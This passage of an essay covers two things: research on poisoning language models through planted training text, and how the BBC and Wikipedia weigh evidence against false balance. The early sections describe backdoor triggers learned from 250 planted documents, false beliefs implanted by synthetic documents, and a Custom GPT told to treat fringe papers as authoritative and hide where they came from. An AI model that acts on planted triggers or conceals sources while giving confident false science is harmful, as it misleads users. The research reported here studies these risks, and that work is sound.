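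Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in each model's training data. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a string of gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

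The result concerns a trigger, a secret phrase that changes the model's behavior only when somebody types it, so it does not show what it would take to change a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. Suppose the company that made a town's lead pipes planted such a trigger. A resident who asked whether the tap water was safe would get the same answer as before, because she would have no reason to type the phrase. The company would benefit only if the planted text changed the answer to her question.

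The two tasks also differ in how much other text competes with the planted documents. A secret phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so a model learns what should follow it almost entirely from the 250 documents. But a document denying that smoking causes lung cancer competes with every reliable page about smoking in the training text. A larger collection usually contains more of those pages, but still hardly any other text with the secret phrase. This would explain why a fixed number of documents was enough for the trigger, and it gives no reason to expect the same when the planted text disputes a scientific consensus.

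Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, and they didn't test whether their triggers still work after later tuning. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

### Beliefs implanted on purpose

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept a falsehood, for example to test how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. Their experiments show how much planted text can influence a model under favourable conditions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took a finished chatbot model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated one false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 claims.

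Slocum and colleagues retrained models on false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The models applied these claims even in tasks only loosely related to them, such as writing the program for a smart oven. The researchers then told the models that part of their training had been false, and had a second model argue with them over four turns. The models mostly kept asserting the plausible claims. In a related test, a smaller model that was allowed to reason before answering wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

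Training implanted claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

A denial that smoking causes cancer would probably be hard to implant, like the false law of gravity, because models are trained on so much text that contradicts it. A false claim about a chemical with three published studies might take hold more easily, like the oven temperature. This fits the evidence from data voids. But the experimenters could train the model on all 40,000 documents, and they controlled the last stage of training, so no later tuning could weaken the claim. A campaign has neither advantage.

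### A rumour about arson

Most of these experiments plant invented claims, but *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used a real rumour from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

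Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a model on the false posts, corrected versions of them or neutral text. They then collected 36 answers from each group to prompts for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 answers from the copies trained on false posts, compared with three from those trained on corrected posts and one from those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to prompts that never mentioned arson.

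They also varied the number and the wording separately. When posts used the misleading wording about arrests but gave the number as 24, the model still learned the arson story, though a fact-checker who looked only at the number would have found no error. The planted passages made up 1.76 per cent of the training text, far more than the 0.1 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The effect varied a lot between training runs, with one producing the claim in two of 12 answers and another in eight.

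In another of their experiments, the effect of false training depended greatly on how it was measured. They trained eight models on false statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France". In direct comparisons between a true and a false answer, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards, the training raised the share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

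In a separate test, a model trained on false statements about capital cities lost 4.39 points on a broad exam, but a model trained on true ones lost nearly as much, so almost all the damage came from the extra training rather than the false content.

### Ten fringe papers and a set of instructions

A chatbot can also draw on documents that people supply after its training. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested this with twenty papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science. Ten were on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number in quantum physics that scientists can measure but can't yet derive from theory.

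The researchers loaded each set of ten papers into a Custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a customer can set up with chosen documents and instructions. It ran on GPT-5.1, which they didn't retrain. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Selecting the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

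Two physicists marked the full answers out of ten for correctness. The table shows shortened versions of four of the eleven questions and answers, and the results for the others were similar. LIGO is the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves.

| Question | Ordinary GPT-5.1 | Marks | With fringe papers and instructions | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law explain the fine-structure constant? | Not yet | 6 and 10 | Yes | 1 and 1 |
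| Can it be derived from the geometry of optimal packing? | No theoretical basis | 7 and 8 | Yes | 0 and 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | Yes, as ripples in spacetime | 7 and 9 | Yes, but not as ripples in spacetime | 1 and 0 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | Yes, dozens of times | 8 and 7 | Yes, but as a different kind of wave | 2 and 2 |

The answers were fluent and detailed, and the team members who weren't physicists couldn't have spotted the errors without help. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions, which could have affected the marks they gave. But the gap is so wide that a more independent marker would probably have found it too.

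Collins and colleagues showed what the builder of an assistant can do. An outside campaign that put the same ten papers online could not tell ChatGPT to trust them or stop it from reading anything else. The experiment had no assistant that received the papers without the instructions, so it can't show how much the papers alone affected the answers. Collins and colleagues suggest that a shift in online discussion alone could change a model's answers on contested science, but they didn't test this.

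However, a company could build an assistant for its own website, supply it with favourable studies and tell it not to mention the others. Customers would see a chatbot that seemed knowledgeable, but not how its evidence had been selected.

Other experiments suggest that models give up false claims more readily when the claims are supplied in a prompt than when they are learned in training. Slocum and colleagues also put false claims in their model's standing instructions, in the most persuasive wording they could find. The model used the claims in its work but often gave them up when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when a small ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. Users can then judge the source, which the instructions about viXra were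 meant to prevent.

Sutradhar and Roger then tried to make a model treat facts supplied in its prompt as its own knowledge. They retrained it on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. On simple questions about new false facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent. The model still abandoned false facts when a user was sceptical more often than models trained on a single fact did. An outside publisher couldn't do this retraining either.

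### An invented disease

Almira Osmanović Thunström, a neuroscientist acting as an outside publisher, invented a disease called bixonimania (spelled "Bixonomania" by SEE Check, a fact-checking site that interviewed her) and put it in a deliberately absurd paper. She placed its authors at the "Department of Advanced Human Trickery" and set some of the research aboard the starship *Enterprise*. She also wrote in the first paragraph that the disease did not exist. Chatbots still began to describe it as real, and researchers cited it in a genuine medical paper.

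Nobody had written about the invented disease bixonimania before her paper, so any chatbot that described it must have drawn on that paper or on something that repeated it. But SEE Check doesn't report how many answers mentioned the disease, or whether the chatbots learned of it in training or looked it up.

Osmanović Thunström concludes that a claim will "become a fact" if it appears often enough in the data. Her experiment can't establish this, because the disease she invented occupied a data void, where nothing contradicted it except the jokes and the disclaimer in her own paper.

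### Planting a controversy

These experiments planted gibberish, preferences, false facts and fringe theories, then measured whether the model repeated them. None planted a controversy. A doubt campaign can succeed even if the model doesn't repeat its claims, because it only needs the question to look open. Even the assistant in Collins and colleagues' experiment, which they had instructed not to compare the two sides, gave confident wrong answers instead of describing a dispute.

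*Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer because it describes further training on mixtures of true and false statements, with the false share at levels such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent. But it measures which of two answers a model prefers. That measure would not detect planted doubt in a model that still preferred "lead in water is dangerous" to "lead in water is safe" but told every user that experts disagree.

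The missing experiment would measure how often a model calls a settled question disputed, before and after false or fringe text is planted. For example, a model might call the danger of lead disputed in 2 of 100 answers before the planting and in 30 of 100 afterwards, yet say in every answer that the evidence points to danger. A test of factual accuracy would give it full marks both times, even though the change would benefit a company that made lead pipes.

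The planted text should resemble what campaigns publish. Without stating anything false, it could quote real dissenters, describe genuine studies that favour one side and call for more research. One comparison group of models would train on the same amount of text about the same subjects, but that text would include the weight of the evidence. Another would train on unrelated text. Researchers would need to include both famous and obscure findings, since the data-void explanation predicts that models are easier to sway on obscure ones. They would also need some questions on which scientists really do disagree, because a model that never called anything disputed would get a perfect score on the settled ones.

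The experiment should then tune some of the models to give both sides of controversial questions and leave the others without that rule. This would test whether a balance norm makes planted doubt more effective. A few hundred articles might be too weak to change a model's account of the science but strong enough to make it treat the subject as controversial, and the rule would then lead it to present both sides. If the planted text had the same effect with and without the rule, the norm would be less of a weakness than it looks.

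Small effects would take many answers to detect. If 5 per cent of answers in one group called a question disputed and 10 per cent did in the other, researchers would need about 430 independent answers from each group to detect the difference reliably. Asking the same few questions hundreds of times wouldn't meet this requirement, because the answers would tend to share the same errors.

A controversy might be easier to plant in a model than a falsehood, because "some scientists dispute this" is true of almost any finding and needn't contradict anything the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues found that plausible claims held up best. But developers also train models to state a consensus plainly, and the small models in Cheon's tests mostly did so even when the user was sceptical.

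Researchers could run the whole experiment on private copies of a model that search a closed collection of pages. They would have good reason to keep the text off the public web, because Osmanović Thunström's joke disease spread from there into someone else's medical paper.

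## Weighting by evidence: the rules of the BBC and Wikipedia

The main alternative to equal space is due weight, which gives each position space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. In a programme about the town's water, the thirtieth chemist might get a sentence, and the other twenty-nine laboratories would get the rest. The airtime would roughly match the results, so listeners could learn something from the format. But somebody has to decide which sources are reliable and how much support each position has, and an editor can avoid both decisions by booking one guest from each side.

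### Steve Jones's review of the BBC

The BBC's charter requires "due impartiality" on controversial subjects, and "due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme. A wildlife programme about evolution can ignore creationism, while one about science and religion may need to discuss it. In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the corporation, asked Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London, to examine how well its science coverage met this standard.

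In the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), Jones assessed the coverage mostly favourably, and researchers at Imperial College London who sampled it found no significant factual errors. But Jones thought news programmes kept bringing dissenters into settled debates. He parodied this with a mathematician who discovers that 2 + 2 = 4, a spokesperson for the Duodecimal Liberation Front who insists on 5, and a presenter who concludes that the answer is something like 4.5 but the debate goes on.

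One of Jones's real examples was a radio item from June 2010 about genetically modified potatoes. A Friends of the Earth campaigner spoke for longer than either the scientist or the BBC's correspondent, and made several claims that Jones considered wrong. Neither man was in the studio to answer her. Jones still wanted the BBC to include critics of these crops, and suggested scientists who worry about genes crossing between species, or economists who think the crops drive peasant farmers out of business.

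Jones also cited a survey from the height of the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Most respondents believed that because the media had given both sides equal time, the evidence must be equal too. The survey can't prove that the coverage caused this belief, but it suggests that people outside the laboratory draw the conclusion a doubt campaign relies on.

Several BBC editors disagreed with Jones. Helen Boaden, the director of BBC News, thought science should follow the same criteria as politics or sport. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on impartiality, said the BBC shouldn't close down an argument while intelligent and articulate opponents remained, though they needn't get equal time. A campaign could easily pass this test by hiring articulate opponents. But Jones also rejected a special exemption for science, because critics could then say the BBC had declared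 itself unwilling to hear criticism. He wanted editors to apply the existing rules with more common sense.

Even Jones sometimes judged fairness by complaints. He noted that many complaints about climate coverage came from an organised campaign, yet he took complaints from both sides as a sign that the BBC was achieving "a measure of impartiality". A broadcaster that tries to draw equal complaints from both sides will shift its coverage towards whichever side complains more.

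### Two interviews with Nigel Lawson

On 13 February 2014 the BBC's morning radio programme *Today* discussed that winter's storms and floods with the climate scientist Brian Hoskins and Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who had founded a group that disputes climate science and policy. The BBC's complaints unit agreed that the programme gave "an inaccurate and misleading impression of the evidence", according to Carbon Brief. Press Gazette reported that the programme's editor, Jamie Angus, replied that the BBC couldn't keep a view off the air because scientists said it was wrong. Ponsford (2014) reported in *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'* that Jones complained in March that BBC News was still making the mistakes he had described three years earlier.

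*Today* invited Lawson back on 10 August 2017 to answer Al Gore, who had a new film about climate change. This time the producers chose not to pair him with a scientist, and asked him about the economics of renewable energy. Lawson moved on to the science anyway. He said all the experts denied any increase in extreme weather, and official figures showed that the average world temperature had slightly declined over the past ten years. The presenter called this "an argument on both sides" and returned to solar power.

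In April 2018 the regulator Ofcom found that the interview had broken the rule on due accuracy in news (Ofcom, 2018). It judged Lawson's statements about British energy prices and subsidies defensible, but both his statements about the climate were false, and nobody had corrected them during the programme. The presenter also had not made clear that most scientists disagreed with him. This was the first breach Ofcom had found since it began regulating the BBC in 2017, according to BBC News' *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards*.

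The BBC had corrected its 2014 mistake by not putting a sceptic beside a scientist, but listeners still heard a minority view without learning that few scientists shared it. The BBC argued that presenters couldn't forensically examine every premise a guest relied on. This is reasonable for claims about energy subsidies, which depend heavily on what counts as a subsidy. Claims about world temperature are easier to check, and Ofcom thought the producers should have expected Lawson to bring up the science.

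The BBC corrected Lawson the next day at 6.50 in the morning, although the interview had gone out after 8.30. Ofcom accepted the correction but pointed out that people tend to listen at the same time each day. The BBC's complaints unit at first described Lawson's two statements as "at the least, contestable". In January 2018 it changed this to "wrong", noting that his foundation had since acknowledged the errors.

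### The guidance of 2018 and later changes

That September the BBC's news director, Fran Unsworth, sent staff a four-page guide to reporting climate change. *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018) reproduces its position that journalists did not need a "denier" to balance the debate, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny that Manchester United had won 2–0. Sceptics could still appear in debates about policy or about how fast and how severely the climate would change. Presenters had to make clear which groups a guest was affiliated with and, potentially, who funded them.

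Due weight should apply to the exception for speed and severity as well as to the main rule. A producer could follow the guidance and still make experts look evenly divided over how much harm warming will do, by setting one of the Energy Department's five authors against one mainstream scientist. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist who reviewed the guidance for Carbon Brief, welcomed it but wanted a clearer explanation of what counts as false balance.

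The BBC's newest editorial guidelines, which took effect on 1 September 2025, put the chapter on impartiality before the one on accuracy, as Broadcast reported in *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. An editor who thinks first about missing voices might repeat the mistake of the 2017 interview, which failed on accuracy, though the new order needn't change any decision. Ofcom has also proposed its first enforceable rules for the BBC's online material, on which it could previously give only a non-binding opinion.

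### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles and argue about them on public discussion pages, so they need a rule that strangers can apply to each other's work. The neutrality policy requires them to represent the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the public doesn't count. If it did, intelligent design's popularity in the United States would entitle it to a large share of an article on biology.

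The policy includes a test from Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders. If a majority holds a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong in Wikipedia, true or not, except perhaps in an article about that view.

A separate Wikipedia guideline deliberately treats fringe theories and mainstream views differently. An article about a fringe theory has to explain the mainstream view, but an article on the mainstream subject need not mention the theory unless independent reliable sources connect the two. So the article on evolution doesn't have to address Michael Behe's arguments at every step. The article on intelligent design describes his argument about irreducible complexity in some detail, alongside biologists' replies,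 and calls intelligent design pseudoscientific in its first sentence.

Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger objected to Wikipedia's article on intelligent design in 2017. He believed intelligent design was completely false, but he called the article "appallingly biased" and said nobody could defend it as neutral. For Sanger, a neutral writer doesn't tell readers which side is right, whereas Wikipedia lets editors state a conclusion as fact when reliable sources overwhelmingly agree on it. Sanger's approach protects readers when editors wrongly treat a question as settled, but when the question is settled, it gives readers less information than the editors have.

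In 2014 supporters of alternative healing petitioned Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, for fairer treatment. He replied that if they published their work in respectable scientific journals, Wikipedia would cover it appropriately. He also called them "lunatic charlatans", which was unnecessary and probably convinced some of them that no evidence would help.

People can also get around the rule by hiding who they are when they edit. In 2013 volunteers traced hundreds of accounts to Wiki-PR, a firm that customers paid to write and protect articles, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia later required paid editors to disclose who pays them. More subtly, a company can get its view into enough journals and newspapers that an honest volunteer may add it while following the policy.

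### When the majority is wrong

Due weight would have given little space to some people who were right. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers, while other doctors blamed stress and acid. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

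Jones put the ulcer case to Helen Boaden. He thought the news should have given the Australians a voice but ignored anyone who blamed demonic possession. Boaden replied that when she covered HIV in Africa, it was legitimate to mention that some local people blamed witchcraft, because their belief was part of the story. Both can be right, since a reporter can describe what people believe without presenting it as a rival medical explanation. Jones admitted that his choice was easy with hindsight.

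Marshall and Warren won acceptance through evidence rather than equal time on the radio. They grew the bacterium in the laboratory, and Marshall swallowed some and developed an inflamed stomach. Later trials showed that antibiotics stopped ulcers from coming back. As that evidence accumulated, due weight would have required giving their view more space. Wegener's theory took much longer to gain acceptance, partly because he couldn't explain what moved the continents. Measurements of the sea floor eventually persuaded geologists. A newspaper that called his theory an interesting minority view in 1930 would have described the state of the science correctly.

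The objection is stronger against Wales's third category, the tiny minority views that are left out entirely. An editor who never looks at the evidence for such a view can't give it more weight later. Due weight also doesn't ensure that dissenters get research money or fair reviews. If the majority controls both, the evidence that should change the weights may never appear.

### When dissent does harm

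Philosophers have tried to say when dissent hinders inquiry instead of helping it. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, proposed four conditions that together are enough to make dissent harmful to knowledge. In the case of the town's water, they would be:

1. Wrongly rejecting the finding of lead would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting chemist broke accepted standards of research, for instance by running the taps for ten minutes before filling his bottles, which flushes out much of the lead.
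3. He took great care to avoid condemning safe pipes and too little to avoid approving dangerous ones.
4. Different people bear those two risks. The company would pay for replacing safe pipes, and the residents would drink the lead.

The second condition protects honest critics. Joseph Berkson's early objections to the smoking studies broke no statistical standards, so they would pass even though the tobacco industry found them useful. The conditions are harder to apply to someone who repeats a good objection after others have answered it, as R. A. Fisher did when he argued that genes might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

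In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), de Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that anyone can reliably identify harmful dissent by such criteria. Dissenters often dispute the accepted standards, so a judge who relies on those standards may have already taken a side. Officials could also use the criteria to silence inconvenient scientists. The two philosophers would rather ask why the public distrusts scientists and whether a policy depends on everyone accepting the science.

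Their warning matters most where dissenters who fail the test are not heard at all. An editor who uses the same conditions to decide how to describe a dissenter can do less damage, since readers still hear the objection. The editor can usefully report whether the dissenter has changed his argument in response to an answer, and whether he says what result would change his mind. Jones used the second of these to distinguish a sceptic from a denialist.

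These tests all apply to dissenting views, but a company may control the majority view. In 1965, an editor who strictly applied due weight would have given nearly all the space on leaded petrol to Robert Kehoe's industry-funded research and treated Clair Patterson as fringe.

### The vaccine page

On 19 November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, reversed its position on vaccines and autism. Its web page had previously reported research showing "no link" between the two, according to HealthDay (2025). In the new version, quoted by ABC News, the agency said the statement that vaccines do not cause autism was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. The agency also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.,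 had long made similar claims.

The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" on its page but added an asterisk. According to Newser's *CDC Adds Asterisk to Page on Autism, Vaccines* (2025), Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote Kennedy needed to be confirmed, said Kennedy had assured him that the CDC would not remove such statements.

No study can rule out every possible effect. Suppose researchers followed 500,000 vaccinated and 500,000 unvaccinated children and found autism in exactly 1 per cent of each group. The margin of error on the difference would be:

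1.96 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 500,000) ≈ 0.0004

They could rule out an increase of more than about 4 cases in 10,000 children, but not an increase of one in a million. A larger study would shrink that margin but could not reduce it to zero. Under the agency's new standard, nobody could say that carrots don't cause autism either. Jones listed demanding impossible standards of proof among the habits of denialists.

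A critic could still fairly ask whether researchers had tested each infant vaccine separately. But an honest answer would specify which vaccines they had studied and how large an effect they could exclude, which is far more informative than "not ruled out".

The change quickly drew opposition. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes Susan Kressly, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who cited more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries. A week later, a group of autism and disability organisations called the new statement false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). The health department replied that it was updating the website to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science" and announced an assessment of the causes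 of autism.

Due weight fails here if an editor treats the CDC as reliable because of its name. One changed page on an official website would then turn a settled question into a dispute between the American government and the paediatricians. The forty studies, produced by researchers in seven countries, hadn't changed, and no single government could withdraw them by editing a website. The assessment the department had just announced couldn't yet count as evidence. An editor who weighed the studies would therefore treat the new claim as having no more scientific support than it had the day before, while reporting the change as important political news.

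If this defence lets editors overrule an official body whenever they judge that politics has influenced it, it also lets them ignore one that has honestly changed its mind. They should ask for the new evidence in both cases, and they may need outside specialists to judge it.

### What an AI system would have to do

A chatbot that follows due weight would also have to choose between weighing sources by name and weighing them by evidence. If it was trained before November 2025, it would have learned the CDC's old position, but it would find the new one if it looked up the page today. Telling the user only that sources conflict would be accurate but unhelpful. A good answer would say that large studies in several countries have found no link, and that the CDC changed its wording in 2025 but didn't base the change on a new result of comparable strength.

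To give such an answer, the system would have to count independent lines of evidence instead of pages. Statisticians have a formula for how much information a group of related measurements contains. If *n* measurements are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If the twenty-nine laboratories worked separately, *r* is 0 and they count as twenty-nine. If they shared a supplier whose faulty chemicals gave their errors a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth only about two. Copies of one article have a correlation of 1, so ten thousand of them on the Pravda network's websites count as one. A chatbot could rarely estimate *r* precisely, but it could check whether several pages cite the same study or use the same samples.

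The chatbot would also need to trace funding, because a sponsor may have chosen which results to publish. If the pipe company had paid the thirtieth chemist, the chatbot should look for the company's other tests and for independent laboratories that had repeated his test. If it couldn't find out who paid for a report, it could say so.

Finally, it would report the minority view and its standing. For the water, it might write that twenty-nine of thirty laboratories found a dangerous level of lead, and that the other found almost none after its chemist flushed the taps. The reason for the disagreement is more useful to readers than the count alone, and including it is fairer to the dissenter, who can reply that he didn't flush them. Koehler's experiments suggest that a long quotation from each side could undo some of the benefit, so the chatbot should keep the minority view short as well as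 label it.

Models don't reliably judge sources in this way. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models real web pages that reached opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Which pages the models' answers followed depended heavily on how relevant a page was to the wording of the question, and little on scientific references or a neutral tone, which people often take as signs of quality. A page that repeated the user's question in its heading could therefore have an advantage over a better study that used different words. The models tested are now old, and references are only a rough sign of quality, since the Hanover Institute's unsigned reports have plenty of them.

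In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, Yang and Menczer (2025) asked nine models to rate news outlets. The models' ratings correlated closely with each other (0.79 on average) but only moderately with those of human experts (0.50). The agreement among models is weak evidence that their ratings are accurate, because models trained on much the same text can share the same mistakes.

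Better ratings of outlets would help against an unknown website, but not against a trusted one that had changed hands or policy. A model that rated the CDC highly on 18 November 2025 would probably have rated it as highly two days later. Researchers could test this by giving a model a respected agency's unsupported claim and several independent studies from lesser-known institutions that contradict it. They would also need to test the reverse case, in which the agency had good new evidence and the older studies were weak, because a model that always distrusted the agency would pass the first test.
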